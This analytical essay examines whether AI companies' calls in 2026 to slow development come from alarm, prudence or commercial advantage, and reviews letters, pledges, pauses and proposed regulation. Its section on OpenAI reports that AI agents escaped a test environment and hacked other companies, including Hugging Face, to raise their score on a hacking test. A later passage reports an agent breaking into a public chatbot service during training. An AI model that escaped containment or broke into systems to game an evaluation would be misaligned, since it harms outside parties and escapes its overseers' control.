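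The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported his warning. According to Malone's *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a newsletter hostile to the companies, Hubinger put the risk above 10% and acknowledged that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. He didn't resign, so he resembles the engineer with the 5% estimate who keeps working, except that his job is to make AI safer, which gives him a better reason to stay.

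Signing a letter takes less sacrifice. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, urged the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development when necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported more than 1,200 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. That is about 6% of the people working on AI at those companies if there are 20,000 of them, which is only a guess. The signers said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. One of them, OpenAI's Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so its employees hardly risked their jobs by signing.

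The founders' pledges involve far more money. Anthropic's co-founders have all promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Altman and Elon Musk have both signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half. A founder with $10 billion would still have $2 billion after giving away 80%, so they would give up little comfort, and nobody can enforce the promise. The pledges also give founders no reason to slow down. A founder who plans to spend a fortune on curing diseases can more easily justify wanting the company to win than one who plans to spend it on luxuries.

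Leopold Aschenbrenner responded to his forecast of powerful AI as an ordinary investor would. After OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, he wrote a long essay predicting superintelligence within the decade and started a fund to invest in companies that would benefit from it. By the middle of 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% in six months. As with other buyers of AI shares, we can't tell his motives from his investments.

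### OpenAI stops after an accident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents did this to get a better score on a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI didn't notice for a week, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* says OpenAI had been speeding up its checks on new models before the accident, as competition grew.

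OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. New monitoring systems now add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models they monitor. Meanwhile, OpenAI had found that Astra, its next model, might be able to break into well-defended systems without human help. Under its own rules, the company then had to tighten security before it could continue development.

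The interruption was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and launched Astra within two weeks. A spokesperson told Fortune that the launch was "a certain number of weeks" late. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for OpenAI. The lost weeks of research probably cost much more.

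It takes very little altruism to explain this. The accident had embarrassed the company and harmed outsiders who could sue, and customers don't want agents that break into other people's computers. Even a selfish company would have stopped to repair its defences. But a more careless one might have paused for two days instead of two weeks, and OpenAI didn't have to tell the public that Astra might be dangerous.

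### September to November 2026

By September, chief executives were raising the idea of slowing down in speeches, as employees had earlier done in letters. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Altman had told his staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month subscription because Astra was using so much computing power. A company short of computing power gives up less by postponing a training run, because it can sell the computing time to customers instead.

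The next day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do. He thought a more capable swarm of them might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. As an example of the harm delay can do, he described his father's death from a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

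The essay proposes three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The second requires common limits among companies in democratic countries, and the third requires agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would appeal to a selfish executive, but an altruistic one who expected rivals to race would have to propose much the same thing.

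Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it to his own proposal for an industry standards body. They agreed despite having distrusted each other for a decade, but none of them announced a slowdown of his own that week.

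WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Several bills were before Congress. One, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". But the House had only that week to act before breaking until after the midterm elections, and its Speaker said legislation couldn't be rushed.

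Politicians had ordinary reasons to hesitate before slowing AI. According to Axios, about 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and those shares made up a record third of American wealth. A president who slowed AI would risk an immediate fall in voters' savings to prevent a disaster that might never happen.

On 29 September Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The United States and China also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. These measures make it easier to see what companies are doing, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

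Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements with outside evaluators that autumn. On 15 October Anthropic said that six people from METR had access resembling an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, and kept the right to remove confidential information and request delays in publication. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says that evaluators haven't received everything that "employee-like access" promised, because the companies also want to protect trade secrets. Even imperfect access matters, since Fudenberg and Koh found that rivals can hold each other to a slower pace only if none of them can race in secret for long.

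Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest share sale on record. Eleven days later Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing backed by government power to block dangerous models, embedded evaluators, safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Congressman Greg Casar replied that people should ban AI too powerful for them to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

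OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours. It suggests shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't specify who would enforce the limits, and that outsiders can't check the perplexity figures OpenAI has published. Companies could easily evade a limit that they measure themselves.

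### Did any company slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in 2026, and Anthropic had done so before.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About a week | Warning about biological weapons |
| April to June 2026 | Anthropic | General release of a Mythos-class model | About two months | The model's hacking ability |
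| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | The Hugging Face hack |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Its largest training run, and Astra's release | Some weeks | The hack, and Astra's hacking ability |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at spotting misuse | Concern about misuse |

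Anthropic postponed its new model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said the delay let the company improve the model's security and alignment, and that he would extend it if progress was too slow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more, while smaller research projects continued.

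This restraint is more demanding than OpenAI's in August, because no accident had forced it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. OpenAI says it too has suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether rivals had similar standards. But TechCrunch linked that pause to further security incidents, including one in which an agent got into a public chatbot service during training.

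The industry nonetheless kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, before announcing its pause on releases. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both defended new releases by saying they meant to moderate the pace, not stop. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis's support for Amodei's essay had no visible effect on that schedule.

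Progress has also stayed fast despite delays to parts of the work. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At twice the old speed, a company could stop completely for six weeks, a much bigger interruption than Anthropic's delay, and still make about 77% more progress that year than it used to make in a full year.

The same is true of Anthropic's new waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it to improve later models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 about five months apart. If work on each model could begin only once the previous one was ready, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by about 9%, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress would lengthen it by 40% to 60%. Either wait would probably cause less delay than that, because researchers can keep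 using older models in the meantime.

### Alarm, prudence or advantage

David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, answered Amodei and Altman on 13 September with the words "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He also said they should "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous lawsuits and customers want reliable products. If they refused to slow down without their preferred regulations, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture, the use of rules to protect established companies from competitors.

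Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces Sacks's charge from a podcast in May 2025 to August 2026, when he said that a federal testing body would become a "DMV for AI" with models waiting in a queue. His position doesn't fit well with Trump's. Regulation can't easily be both a scheme to enrich the leading companies and something that would bankrupt them, although weak rules might enrich them and strict rules might bankrupt them.

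Sincere alarm, enlightened self-interest and a search for advantage would all lead an executive to publicly call for a slowdown, but they should lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

| | Alarm held back by competition | Enlightened self-interest | Search for advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowing down alone** | Somewhat, even without an accident | When an accident would hurt the company | When it costs little or wins favour |
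| **Preferred rules** | Strict, above all for the leaders | Strict enough to prevent disasters that would hurt the company | Hardest for newcomers to meet |
| **If every rival could verifiably stop** | Stop | Stop while the company is in danger | Find a reason to continue |
| **Harm that would fall only on outsiders** | Pay to prevent it | Do what the law requires | Try to weaken the law |

Alarm explains Anthropic's delay fairly well, because no accident prompted it and Google was still releasing models. But prudence could explain it too. The Associated Press put the company's value after its first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. An accident that halved that value would cost shareholders about $875 billion, so a $10 billion delay would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an accident by just over one percentage point. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's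 shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced it in an essay, although the essay also contained other news.

The share sale gives some support to the cynical reading. Anthropic filed a draft prospectus in early June, as The Decoder reported, around the time it called for a worldwide mechanism to pause AI. It released its best models ten days before the sale and announced the pause in releases after it, as a company seeking the highest price for its shares might do. But it also repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against profit. On the eve of the sale, it said it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Warnings like these can make a company's technology sound impressive, but they also give buyers a reason to pay less.

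The politics of the autumn are just as hard to interpret. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that the "policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it. Amodei published his principles in November, when Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies that expect regulation have a selfish reason to help write it. Malone recalls that Chicago's large meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1906, got taxpayers to fund it, and left smaller competitors with the burden of complying.

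The details of the proposed rules are better evidence about regulatory capture than the timing. The Frontier Act's strictest requirements apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, according to the newsletter amuse in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. These thresholds burden the leaders and spare newcomers, the opposite of what regulatory capture would require. The remaining worry in amuse is that companies might have to wait for inspections because there are too few licensed inspectors.

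A draft bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices, and that leaked in the autumn, is less reassuring. It would have overridden parts of state law and required the government to ask a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that some members of Congress won't support any safety law that doesn't also limit regulation, but he considers the compromise unacceptable. Amodei's November essay takes a stricter position than the bill. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm even if they follow the rules, which a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to request.

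In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes a public argument over Anthropic's record. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, its abandoned promise to pause, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that Anthropic had given up money by delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, blocking many legitimate biology questions to prevent misuse, and giving 5% in stock to a fund for the public benefit. If that means 5% of the company, it was worth about $88 billion after the first day of trading.

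Amodei's list also includes the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and labelled the company a supply chain risk. This was a real sacrifice over a harm that would fall mostly on outsiders, so Anthropic will sometimes give up money on principle. It has been much less willing to give up its place in the AI race, which is the subject of most of Calvin's list.

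Mowshowitz, repeating a request from Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every developer in the world joined it. Amodei's answer would help to separate the motives. If only competition keeps him from stopping, he should say yes. Answering no wouldn't prove greed, because he also thinks that AI will cure diseases and that companies can build it safely, but it would mean that competition isn't the main obstacle to his stopping.

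Actions would be more convincing than statements. Anthropic has to decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. If it waits several more months while Google and OpenAI move ahead and its own share price falls, the decision would be hard to explain as prudence or a search for advantage. Starting on time would be weaker evidence about its motives, since the safeguards might really be ready. METR's staff are in a position to judge whether they are, but others will see the findings only if Anthropic lets METR publish them.
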